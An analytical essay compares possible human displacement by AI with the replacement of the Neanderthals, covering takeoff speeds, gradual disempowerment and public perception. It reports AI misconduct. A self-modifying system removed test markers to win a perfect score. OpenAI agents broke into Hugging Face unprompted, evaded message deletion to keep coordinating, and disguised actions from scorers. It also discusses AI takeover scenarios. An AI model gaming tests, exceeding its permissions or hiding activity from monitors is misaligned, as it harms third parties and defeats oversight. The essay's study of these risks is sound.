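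The last figure is for one variant per generation. With ten, it falls to 3.9. Lo and Zhao cite an example of large-scale search in which roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents worked in parallel on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, and reached a solution in about 88 hours.

Lo and Zhao prove that agent-directed adaptation is fastest and Darwinian adaptation slowest, provided that learning closes more than 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap each generation, where Δ is the initial growth advantage of the well-adapted lineage. Here Δ is 0.081, so the threshold is 7.8%, and the 10% in the example is only just above it. When learning closes only 1% of the gap each generation, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations, longer than with selection alone.

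The change of mechanism cuts the number of generations from 145 to 6.2, a factor of 23. If generations also shorten from 25 years to six months, a factor of 50, the total time falls from about 3,600 years to about three years.

Under selection alone, the population adapts only if the well-adapted minority replaces everyone else. If that minority is ten times rarer, this takes about 28 generations longer. If it doesn't exist, the population never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation. With learning, the majority can improve "rather than wait to be replaced", as Lo and Zhao put it. As the majority improves, the minority loses its advantage. In the example, the minority would typically grow from 1 in 10,000 to only about 1.5 in 10,000 before its advantage disappeared.

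Learning differs from the Darwinian process in kind as well as speed. It can make the replacement unnecessary, whereas speeding up the Darwinian process only makes the replacement happen sooner.

Lo and Zhao's model doesn't show that humans can learn their way out of displacement by AI, because it describes how AI systems adapt, not a contest between AI and people. Its well-adapted lineage also doesn't improve while the others catch up, whereas AI is likely to keep improving. If the newcomers improve by a fixed amount each generation and the residents then close 10% of the gap, the gap settles at nine times that amount. Some advantages may also be impossible to learn, since a person who learns to use an AI system still can't make 10,000 copies of themselves.

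Learning and search can also go wrong in a way that selection doesn't. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, while a designed system moves toward whatever its evaluator rewards. If the evaluator rewards the wrong thing, more search gets the system to the wrong result sooner. Lo and Zhao mention the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that rewrites its own code. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that a test used to detect false claims about tool use.

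In the model, selection eventually corrects such errors, but it can take a long time. If the evaluator aimed for a 55% mix when 60% was best, the advantage of the lineage with the right mix would fall to about 0.005 per generation, a sixteenth of what it was at the start. We can't use the Neanderthal case to estimate how likely such errors are, because nobody was designing *Homo sapiens*.

### Would slower change be acceptable?

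In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson suggests that an economy dominated by AI might grow so fast that living people see changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years. He thinks much of the fear of AI is really fear of change, which people don't notice when it is slow or far in the future.

Hanson developed this argument in a series of recorded conversations that year, several of which Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Human values have already changed enormously, for example in religion, family life and attitudes to authority. Hanson expects them to change faster than before even without AI, because the economy now doubles about every 15 years, compared with every 1,000 years a few centuries ago. Our descendants would therefore become very different from us and take our place in any case, but AI would make this happen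 soon enough for us to see it.

Hanson's summary of the conversations, *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, adds that people's views on AI differ mainly in how strongly they side with humans against it. People accept strange values in their great-grandchildren that they would not accept in a machine.

The Neanderthals are an awkward case for this argument. People still have descendants even if their great-grandchildren hold strange values. The Neanderthals left some descendants, but most of the ancestors of later Europeans were other people. Hanson would count AI systems as our descendants because they inherit our culture, and much of the disagreement is about whether that is enough.

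Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, told Hanson that the rate of change was the key factor. In Lantz's paraphrase, people can accept a change of 1% per generation even if it eventually leads somewhere very different. An abrupt takeover is more worrying, partly because people have less chance to influence what replaces them. One of Aaronson's examples of this was the meeting between *Homo sapiens* and earlier human species. Hanson answered that the worry was then about fast change in general, not about AI.

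The replacement of the Neanderthals was gradual. With an s of 0.05, the newcomers' share never rose by more than 1.25 percentage points per generation, close to the rate Aaronson thought people would accept. Neanderthals still disappeared, so a slow pace alone doesn't make the result acceptable to those who are replaced.

### Grace's replies

Katja Grace, whose *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* examines the usual argument for catastrophe, questioned whether human values had changed so much. In Lantz's paraphrase, she suggested that people change their minds about how to get what they want but keep core values such as happiness. Hanson replied that people in ancient times cared much less about happiness than we do. Grace then suggested that biology limits what humans can value, whereas an AI could value anything. Hanson answered that anthropologists have found that human values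 vary enormously, and that companies will make AI systems act as if they share our values because such systems sell better.

Grace also feared a future in which a number in a ledger keeps growing and nobody experiences anything. Hanson expected that customers who cared about this would pay for AI systems that had experiences. Grace doubted that developers could simply add conscious joy, and thought people might prefer assistants without it.

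Hanson's answer seems weak. He also says that nobody will ever see physical proof of consciousness, so customers couldn't check whether what they bought was conscious. A company could sell them a convincing imitation, and he gives little reason to think that an imitation would cost more to produce than real experience.

Grace also asked whether delaying change could give people more control over future values. Hanson doubted that it would matter in the long run. He argued that if the engineers of 1960 had spent 20 years thinking about computers before building any more, they probably wouldn't have learned much.

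Grace is also the main author of AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 wiki page that gives a reason to worry about speed itself. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose what to do. If events move too fast, people lose control even over changes they might have welcomed at a slower pace. This answers Hanson's suggestion that worrying about speed is just worrying about change. The page also lists objections, including that AI could help people detect and respond to risks faster, and that civilizations may never have depended much on deliberate steering to survive.

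Hanson is more relaxed about people's ability to keep up. He told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that the economy could double every year and "we" would still be adapting. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said whoever dominated the economy. By that standard, the replacement of the Neanderthals in Europe 40,000 years ago would count as successful adaptation, because modern humans became dominant there.

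### Carlsmith's reply

In his January 2024 essay *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes both parts of Hanson's argument, that AI will be similar to us and that our human descendants will be very different from us.

Carlsmith thinks the first half needs more argument. Companies may train AI to fit into a human economy, but it doesn't follow that AI will have human-like values. Hanson relies on law and competition to keep the peace, as they do among people. Carlsmith doubts that laws would continue to protect humans if AI systems held most of the hard power.

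Carlsmith takes the second half more seriously but draws the opposite conclusion. Suppose human values would drift until our descendants created a world that we would find worthless even after careful thought. That would give anyone who cares about the future a reason to seek more control over human change as well, rather than a reason to worry less about AI.

Hanson points out that people are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix human values in place. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their values, and even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve after reflection. Perhaps Aristotle could have come to see that slavery was wrong, but Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he thinks reason has had only a modest influence on how values change.

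Hanson had already partly answered this in the 2023 conversations. He doubted that anyone could control the values of AI indefinitely, and thought that beings whose values could never change would be greatly impoverished. Controlling change across the world would also require some form of global government, which he considers very dangerous. These are serious reasons to doubt that control is possible or worthwhile, but they don't make the uncontrolled future any better.

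Carlsmith shares some of the discomfort about controlling future people, and asks in a follow-up essay whether the usual arguments about AI would also count against most humans, since people's values differ too and might diverge further if each person had enormous power. But Carlsmith thinks many humans would still do far better than an AI that filled the universe with paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal.

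Hanson seems right that some fear of AI is fear of change that has become visible. But people object to more than the speed. If AI took 5,000 years to replace humanity, Grace would have less reason to worry that we won't have time to choose, but just as much reason to worry about a world without experience.

### What the comparison can still support

The Neanderthal case shows that a population of intelligent, adaptable people can disappear after another population moves in, even if the newcomers' advantage is small and none of them intends that outcome. It can't be used to estimate how likely this is with AI, just as the pneumonia deaths of 1900 show that pneumonia can kill but can't be used to estimate a patient's chances today.

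The Neanderthals disappeared even though *Homo sapiens* had no united front, only scattered bands that probably knew nothing of most of the others. This matters for a common objection to stories of AI takeover. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that AI systems would have diverse interests and wouldn't unite against humans, so a violent takeover would be hard to organise. That may well be true of a coup, but the Neanderthal case suggests that a species can be replaced without one.

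We can't use the comparison to predict when AI might displace humans. The replacement of the Neanderthals took several thousand years in Europe, but we can't infer AI's growth advantage or the length of its generations from that.

The comparison also can't support a forecast of how people will respond to AI. Nobody knows how quickly Neanderthals learned from modern humans, or whether faster learning would have saved them. To judge whether people can respond to AI in time, we need evidence from people who could see a change coming and had only years to act.

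## Is fast displacement more dangerous than slow displacement?

Fast displacement by AI is more dangerous than slow displacement if people would use the extra time to prevent or soften it. Whether they have enough time depends on their response time, which is how long they take to detect a threat, decide what to do and act.

Suppose people detect a threat when it has reached a tenth of its dangerous level. It then needs about 3.3 doublings to reach that level, since 2^3.3 is about 10. People have about 3,300 years to respond if each doubling takes a millennium, but only about 20 months if each takes six months.

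Institutions don't speed up to match the pace of displacement. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began in August 2026, about 5.3 years later. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take people. At its average pace since 2019, it doubles almost ten times in that time.

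The table shows how early a response as slow as the AI Act would have to start.

| Time per doubling | Time from a tenth of the dangerous level to the full level | Level at which a 5.3-year response must start |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 3,300 years | 99.6% |
| 10 years | 33 years | 69% |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 2.5% |
| 6 months | 20 months | 0.06% |

In the top row, people can wait to act until the threat has nearly reached its dangerous level, but in the bottom row they have to start when it is at less than a thousandth of that level, and few people would believe in it that early.

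Governments can act much faster in an emergency. In 2008, the US Congress approved $700 billion for failing banks within two weeks of the Treasury's request. But that crisis was already under way, and Congress had one problem to deal with. If AI packed a century of technological change into five years, governments would face 20 years' worth of new problems every year.

Speed can also make the same displacement more harmful, even if nobody could have stopped it. If careers last 40 years, employers can shrink an occupation by about 2.5% a year just by not replacing people who retire. If it shrinks by half in two years, many people lose their jobs.

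A population can die out over thousands of years without anyone dying early if slightly too few children are born. Even if nobody had another child, some people alive today would still be alive in a century, so AI could make humans extinct within 20 years only if most people died early.

### The takeoff debate

Researchers have argued about speed mostly in terms of takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three cases by how much time they leave for a response:

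- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives people time to adapt.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People can respond, but mostly with the institutions they already have.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so everything depends on earlier preparations. Bostrom writes that "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

In Bostrom's model, the speed of progress is the effort put into making AI smarter, divided by how hard that is to do. Effort should rise once AI reaches human level, first because the AI attracts money and later because it does much of the research itself.

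If the effort put into improving an AI grows in proportion to its intelligence and the difficulty of improving it stays the same, its intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If the difficulty also falls in proportion, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With a first doubling of six months, the AI takes 20 months to go from a tenth of the dangerous level to the full level in the first case, and 11 months in the second.

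Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, finds his argument unconvincing. It most doubts the assumption that, by the time AI reaches human level, progress will already be explosive or AI will be close to driving most of its own improvement. Anthropic estimates that Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, which weakens this objection.

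Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, made the best-known case for a slow takeoff. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

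"Slow" can be misleading here. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a hypothetical AI that can do any human job and whose output triples every year. When AI and human output are equal, at 1 unit each, the total is 2 units. A year later it is 4, so the economy has doubled in one year. Four years before the two were equal, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total roughly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling.

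This counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though AI goes from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. Bostrom would call it moderate. Definitions of "fast" vary too, since Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord count a takeoff of some months as fast.

A slower takeoff lets researchers experiment on weaker systems before dangerous ones exist. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* makes this point but adds that it helps only if AI with, say, twice human ability goes wrong in similar ways to far more capable AI. The essay also argues that a slower takeoff could be more dangerous in one respect, because people might well halt a single project that plainly threatened a sudden takeoff, while researchers who advance in small steps may never stop to evaluate the risk of each one.

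In November 2026, Christiano began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless*. By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people have no more chance of stopping them than one person has of stopping the US military. He considers a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

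Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). That figure is compatible with the earlier one if most of the risk comes in the second and third years. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) gives a higher number, a one in three chance on the current trajectory that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. This second estimate is about AI's capability, and an AI able to take over might not do so.

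These are one researcher's judgements, and I'd hesitate to read much into the exact percentages even if they came from ten researchers. They don't contradict the 2018 essay, because a takeoff can be slow by the essay's definition and still leave people less time than the EU needed for the AI Act.

### Adapting before it is too late

Biologists study a similar race between decline and response. In evolutionary rescue, a population heading for extinction recovers because individuals that can cope with the new conditions multiply before the others have all died. *Evolutionary Rescue* (Bell, 2017) describes the population's size over time as a U-shaped curve.

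For example, suppose a new disease reaches a population of 10,000 animals, of which 10 are resistant. The vulnerable animals decline by 20% per generation while the resistant ones increase by 20%. The population falls to about 450 after 17 or 18 generations and is back at 10,000 after 38. If resistance were equally rare in a population of 100, there would usually be no resistant animals, and the population would die out unless a helpful mutation appeared in time.

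Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez of McGill University exposed hundreds of yeast populations to normally lethal amounts of salt. Some populations recovered within 25 generations, but only if they had started out large enough. According to McGill, the two later used a robot to follow more than 2,000 yeast populations and found that the chance of recovery depended on how severe the change was, how fast it came and how much salt the yeast had been exposed to before.

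In *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate* (2013), Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues grew hundreds of populations of the bacterium *E. coli* and raised the dose of an antibiotic at a gradual, moderate or rapid rate. The University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013) describes the experiment's set-up.

Survivors of the gradual and moderate increases often had several mutations. The researchers put each mutation into bacteria separately and found that some helped only at low doses. Those mutations were not enough for a population to survive the highest dose, but they made it easier to acquire others that were. Benjamin Kerr, one of the researchers, explained that a population suddenly exposed to the high dose cannot acquire resistance in these two steps (Science 2.0).

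Safety methods for AI could work the same way. A method that controls only today's systems might still help researchers develop one for the next generation, if they have time before that generation arrives.

The parallel is looser for people themselves. Bell cites a calculation that a population can keep up indefinitely with a change of at most about 0.1 standard deviations per generation. If the standard deviation of adult height is 7 cm, a population could keep up as long as the best height shifted by no more than about 0.7 cm every 25 years. Ten years is less than half a human generation, so people can't adapt to AI by inheritance. They would have to rely on learning and institutions, and nobody has worked out a similar limit for those.

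Even in biology, faster change can help a population survive. If a high dose of antibiotic kills all the vulnerable bacteria at once, any resistant ones already present can spread without competition. In some models of populations in several connected habitats, evolution is more likely to prevent extinction when all the habitats deteriorate quickly. There is little direct evidence of evolution saving populations in the wild, because it is hard to show that a population recovered by evolving and not because its environment improved, as *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* explains.

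### Gradual disempowerment

Slow change has so far been safer because it leaves time to respond, but people can lose the ability to respond while they still have plenty of time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could end human influence through many small steps, without a sudden jump in ability or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to take power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. AI would remove that need in all three.

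Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want, so companies make those things. If AI does the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses customers to one that doesn't. As wages shrink, people have less say over what the economy produces.

Culture has always passed through human minds. People write songs and decide which ones to repeat, and ideas that badly harm their believers tend to lose followers. If AI systems produce much of what people read and watch, and even provide companionship, ideas that people would not have chosen, or that exploit their weaknesses, can spread.

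States depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives governments a reason to listen to them. A government that is funded by taxes on AI profits and uses AI to run its offices and army has much less reason to listen. People might still vote, but a strike would put less pressure on a government that ignored the result.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that it can be hard to use one of these systems to repair another, for instance by passing laws that protect human jobs. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which brings in more profit and makes the next law harder to pass. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to outpace regulators, so a process that looks gradual can still be too fast for institutions.

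An invented example shows how much a gradual loss of influence could matter. Suppose people have a 5% chance each year of stopping the process. Over 50 years, their chance of stopping it is 92%. If the yearly chance instead falls steadily, halving every five years as they lose influence, their overall chance is only about 32%, and another 50 years would add almost nothing.

Slow displacement is therefore safer only while people keep enough power to use the extra time. The extra years would help a lot if people's influence also declined more slowly, but if it declined just as quickly, the delay would hardly help them prevent the final loss of their livelihoods or lives.

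Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out most of what societies do under pressure. It includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and nobody mounts serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, fight over AI and change course, and so considers a smooth slide one of the less likely futures.

Jedlička's criticism seems fair about how smooth the displacement would be, but less fair about how dangerous it would be. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but think it would fail because those who resist lose out to those who don't. Jedlička would have to show that this competition is weaker than they suppose. Conflict also wouldn't guarantee safety. Jedlička compares the expectation of advanced AI to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is failing, and thinks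 the most serious disruption might come from how people react to that expectation.

### Even a gentle takeoff

Raymond Arnold thinks a slow, fairly benign takeoff would still end badly. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025), he grants a series of optimistic assumptions, most of which he finds unrealistic: AI systems are somewhat kind, researchers run useful experiments on them, defences catch early attempts to seize power, and Earth becomes a protected zone. He does not assume a full solution to alignment, the problem of making AI reliably want what people want.

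Arnold's guess is that most biological humans then die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years. The argument runs as follows:

1. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify.
2. At least one lineage of them will be "grabby", meaning that it takes as many resources as it can.
3. No single authority is strong enough to stop it.
4. At first everyone can expand into unused parts of the solar system, but these eventually run out.
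5. After that, grabby lineages grow at the expense of the others, and kindness to humans becomes a cost that they can avoid.

Arnold compares this to playing Factorio, a computer game about building factories on an alien planet. He tried not to harm the local creatures, but the only oil he could find at first lay under one of their colonies, and he thought how convenient it would be if they weren't there.

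Arnold expects digital minds to run hundreds or thousands of times faster than human ones, so a few decades could be long enough for evolution. At a thousand times human speed, ten calendar years contain 10,000 years of AI time, longer than most estimates of the overlap between *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals in Europe.

Under the replacement formula, a grabby lineage that starts at a millionth of the size of its rivals and has a growth advantage of 0.05 per generation would match its rivals in size after 276 generations. That is about five years if an AI generation lasts a week, which fits Arnold's estimate easily, but 138 years if it lasts six months, which doesn't. The speed of replacement therefore depends largely on whether AI lineages change through fast copying or through slower rounds of training and deployment.

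I would question step 3, and Arnold accepts that AI systems that foresaw this outcome could agree to prevent it. But they would have to do so while the systems that still cared were dominant, and a one-year delay might be too long. Arnold proposes a permanent safeguard powerful enough to police every lineage and wise enough not to stop everything interesting.

One commenter on the essay finds that remedy as frightening as the problem it is meant to solve. The commenter argues that nobody who saw an early steam engine in 1712 could have planned a safe route to the present, and that handing someone control over the future might produce a tyranny with no escape. Another points out that if humans can defend a region of space, they could lose the rest of the universe without going extinct.

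A third commenter doubts that speed matters much, citing *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species that competed with smarter relatives and died out a little over 100,000 years ago. In this commenter's view, humans stop making the decisions whether takeoff lasts 5 months, 5 years or 20 years. The commenter still supports a halt to AI development, because every year of delay gives people another year of life. Even someone who thinks the end is certain therefore has a reason to prefer slow displacement.

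### Is a peaceful loss a harm?

Matthew Barnett questions whether gradual disempowerment would be bad. In January 2025 comments on Kulveit's Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, he gave the example of the aristocracy, which lost influence during the industrial revolution. Few people now regard this as a disaster. Aristocrats did not necessarily live worse as their class declined, because the economy was growing, and many other people lived better. AI systems might also have interests that deserve moral weight.

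Ian Turner asked what humans would have to trade if machines were better at almost everything. Barnett answered that humans would own land, businesses and investments, and could live comfortably without working, as retired people do. He said laws would protect them, as laws now protect each individual from the far greater power of everyone else.

Turner was not persuaded, arguing that chimpanzees could not have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their forests. Turner also argued that if AI systems manage money better than people do, they should eventually own nearly everything.

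Some arithmetic supports both of them on the second point. Suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth and earn 5% a year on it, while AI systems earn 10%, and everyone reinvests everything. Humans own slightly less than half of all wealth after 100 years and less than 1% after 200. But human wealth grows about 130-fold in the first century. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, this is relative disempowerment, a smaller share of power, rather than absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure what they need.

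Owning assets protects people only if money still buys what they need. AI systems with most of the wealth could bid up the price of land and energy, which humans can't do without. They could also change the law, which would put people's ownership itself in doubt.

The aristocracy is a weaker precedent than Barnett suggests, because aristocrats could take jobs, vote and marry into other families. How fast they lost power also seems to have mattered. British aristocrats lost power over more than a century, and many kept their estates. The Russian nobility lost its land by decree in 1917, and many nobles fled or died in the years that followed. Revolution explains much of the difference, but a class that declines slowly also has time to sell land, learn professions and make allies.

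### What slowness did for the Neanderthals

Having thousands of years to respond was no use to the Neanderthals if nobody could detect the trend, even though the response-time argument implies that they were in a very good position.

The slow pace left time for interbreeding. If one child of mixed parentage in each generation grew up and had descendants, an overlap of 80 to 300 generations would have produced 80 to 300 such children, while an overlap of one lifetime would have produced two or three. But time alone wasn't enough, since the long overlap in Europe seems to have added little to the Neanderthal DNA in people today.

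Hanson points out that AI systems inherit human culture. They would do so even if they displaced people within a few years, but slower displacement would give people more chance to decide what they pass on.

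## Is fast change easier to notice?

A 60-year-old Neanderthal might have seen modern humans' share of the population rise by two or three percentage points since childhood. By contrast, a 12-year-old today can remember life before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

Faster change is easier to see because the present differs more from what people remember. In the Neanderthal example, reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 52.5% took two counts of about 3,200 people each. The number needed falls with the square of the difference, so a rise ten times as large, to 75%, would take two counts of only about 32 people each, and most people know that many others.

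Modern societies also have evidence that doesn't depend on memory. Researchers test new AI models soon after release, pollsters repeat the same questions for years, and companies sometimes publish reports when their systems misbehave.

### What people have noticed so far

In a poll of 2,140 US adults in late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly".

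The same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys with random samples and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five.

People can be uneasy about AI without knowing much about what it can do. Anthropic's survey from August 2026 is a better test of what they have noticed, because it asked the public and the company's own staff mostly the same questions. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results, reports that the 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees surveyed largely agreed on what AI could already do. The employees build and use AI models every day, so the public's view of current AI is probably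 not far out of date.

The US adults and the staff agreed less about how useful AI is. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 26% of the adults who use AI at work said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff. The adults came from an online panel that anyone could join, which leaves out people who don't use the internet and may know least about AI.

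### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to get a good score on a test of hacking skills, and nobody had told them to break in.

The table shows how the incident came to light. Most of the dates come from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, and from Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

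| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | OpenAI's agents begin leaving messages for one another on an internal system |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI deletes the messages |
| 8 July | The agents find another way to communicate |
| 9 to 13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were responsible |
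| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | Independent investigators publish their findings |

Hugging Face noticed the attack within days. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI-assisted monitoring system raised the alarm, and other AI tools then analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Even so, Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents had carried out the attack.

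OpenAI took longer, although the agents were its own. It had found their messages on 4 July, but only after the traffic caused an outage, and four days later the agents were communicating again. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the attack. That was how OpenAI found out, about ten weeks after the first messages.

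The scale of the incident took longer still to emerge. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that agents coordinated on an unapproved message board. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed that only a few agents were involved. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) reports that about 1,200 were involved, though OpenAI had meant to keep them all apart, and that about 700 of them worked on the attack. In roughly 7% of the records the investigators examined, agents had disguised some of what they were doing. They were trying to fool an automated scoring program, but the same tricks could have misled a human reader.

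The public therefore knew about the break-in within a week of its start and knew who was responsible after 12 days, but didn't learn how many agents had taken part for almost seven weeks. That is still far quicker than anything in the Neanderthal case. It depended on a victim outside OpenAI that had its own records and users to warn. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, and if they had attacked only those, outsiders might have heard much less.

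Earlier warnings included a May 2026 METR report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of the agents tried to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Getting used to it

Even people who notice a change may soon stop remarking on it. In a 2019 study of more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States, Frances Moore, Nick Obradovich and colleagues found that people posted more about the weather when the temperature was unusual for the place and time of year. The effect faded if the same temperatures kept coming back. The researchers estimated that people's idea of normal weather is based on roughly the last two to eight years.

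People hadn't adapted to the weather, though. The wording of their posts was just as gloomy in extreme temperatures even after they had stopped mentioning the temperature.

A person with a memory of that length would not notice the replacement of the Neanderthals but would notice the progress of AI. Over five years, the middle of the range, a growth advantage of 0.05 raises the newcomers' share of a mixed population by at most a quarter of a percentage point. In the same time, METR's time horizon for AI grows about 600-fold at its average pace since 2019.

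Attitudes to AI may settle faster than that. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives the share of US adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Concern about AI jumped between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and has hardly changed since, while METR's measure has doubled about eight times. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years, then worsened in 2026. In the 2026 survey, nearly four in ten said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

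Habituation is one explanation, but Pew's question may also be too coarse to show a change. Someone who was slightly worried in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. The question is also about daily life, where AI may have changed less than it has in tests. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) call AI underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory.

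### Guessing what comes next

People can notice how far AI has come and still misjudge where it is going. In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series of numbers that grew exponentially and asked them to extend the series by intuition. In one example, a pollution index rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index should be around 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of people to give an answer less than a tenth of the correct one. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

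The error was larger when the numbers grew faster. Suppose the best AI model can do tasks that take people an hour, and a year ago it could manage only 17-minute tasks, which is growth by a factor of 3.6. Someone who expects another 43 minutes each year will predict a little under 4 hours in four years' time. If the growth continues at the same rate, the actual figure will be 168 hours. If the same 3.6-fold growth had taken ten years, the same method would predict about 1.3 hours in four years' time, and the actual figure would be 1.7.

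This bias affected how people responded to COVID-19. In March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans tended to think of the virus as spreading by a constant number of cases each day. Participants told to avoid this mistake saw the growth as faster and were more willing to support social distancing. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people made smaller errors when they read how long cases took to double than when they read a daily growth rate. METR reports AI progress as a doubling time, which may help readers judge its speed more accurately.

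In a Quinnipiac University Poll from March 2026, a slight majority of Americans said AI had developed faster than they expected. Anthropic's survey found that US adults and staff disagreed most about the future. 39% of US adults and 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. On average, US workers thought AI would be able to do the work that takes up 28% of their working hours by then, while staff said 75%.

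If the two groups agree about the present, they must be extrapolating from it differently, and either could be wrong. Anthropic's employees see models before release, but they also chose to work for a company whose success depends on rapid progress. The public may be moving toward the employees' view. When the pollster repeated the survey in September, the figure had risen from 39% to 44%.

### Was there a fire alarm?

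In his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event would signal that it was time to start worrying about advanced AI. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where volunteers were filling in a questionnaire. Of the volunteers who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

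In Yudkowsky's view, smoke is already good evidence of a fire, and a fire alarm adds the knowledge that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected advanced AI to give signs of its approach but no such shared signal, partly because even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. Researchers also spend their days on what their systems can't yet do, which makes advanced AI seem distant.

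Part of this argument looks weaker in 2026, because the worry can't be very embarrassing any more if 73% of Americans tell a pollster that AI might threaten human survival. But people answer pollsters in private and risk nothing by doing so, while the volunteers in the smoky room had to act in front of others.

The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't seem to have alarmed Americans much. In March, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September, two months after the break-in, 53% did. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* puts the share who hold that view at 63% in February, and Labow reports 64% for September. Pew's question differs from the one Labow reports, and the wording matters, since YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. Still, if the break-in had caused real alarm, the increase should have been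 too large for differences in wording to hide.

People also still disagreed about what the danger was. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own, although agents had just done so. Among specialists, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot, while others saw it mainly as bad engineering.

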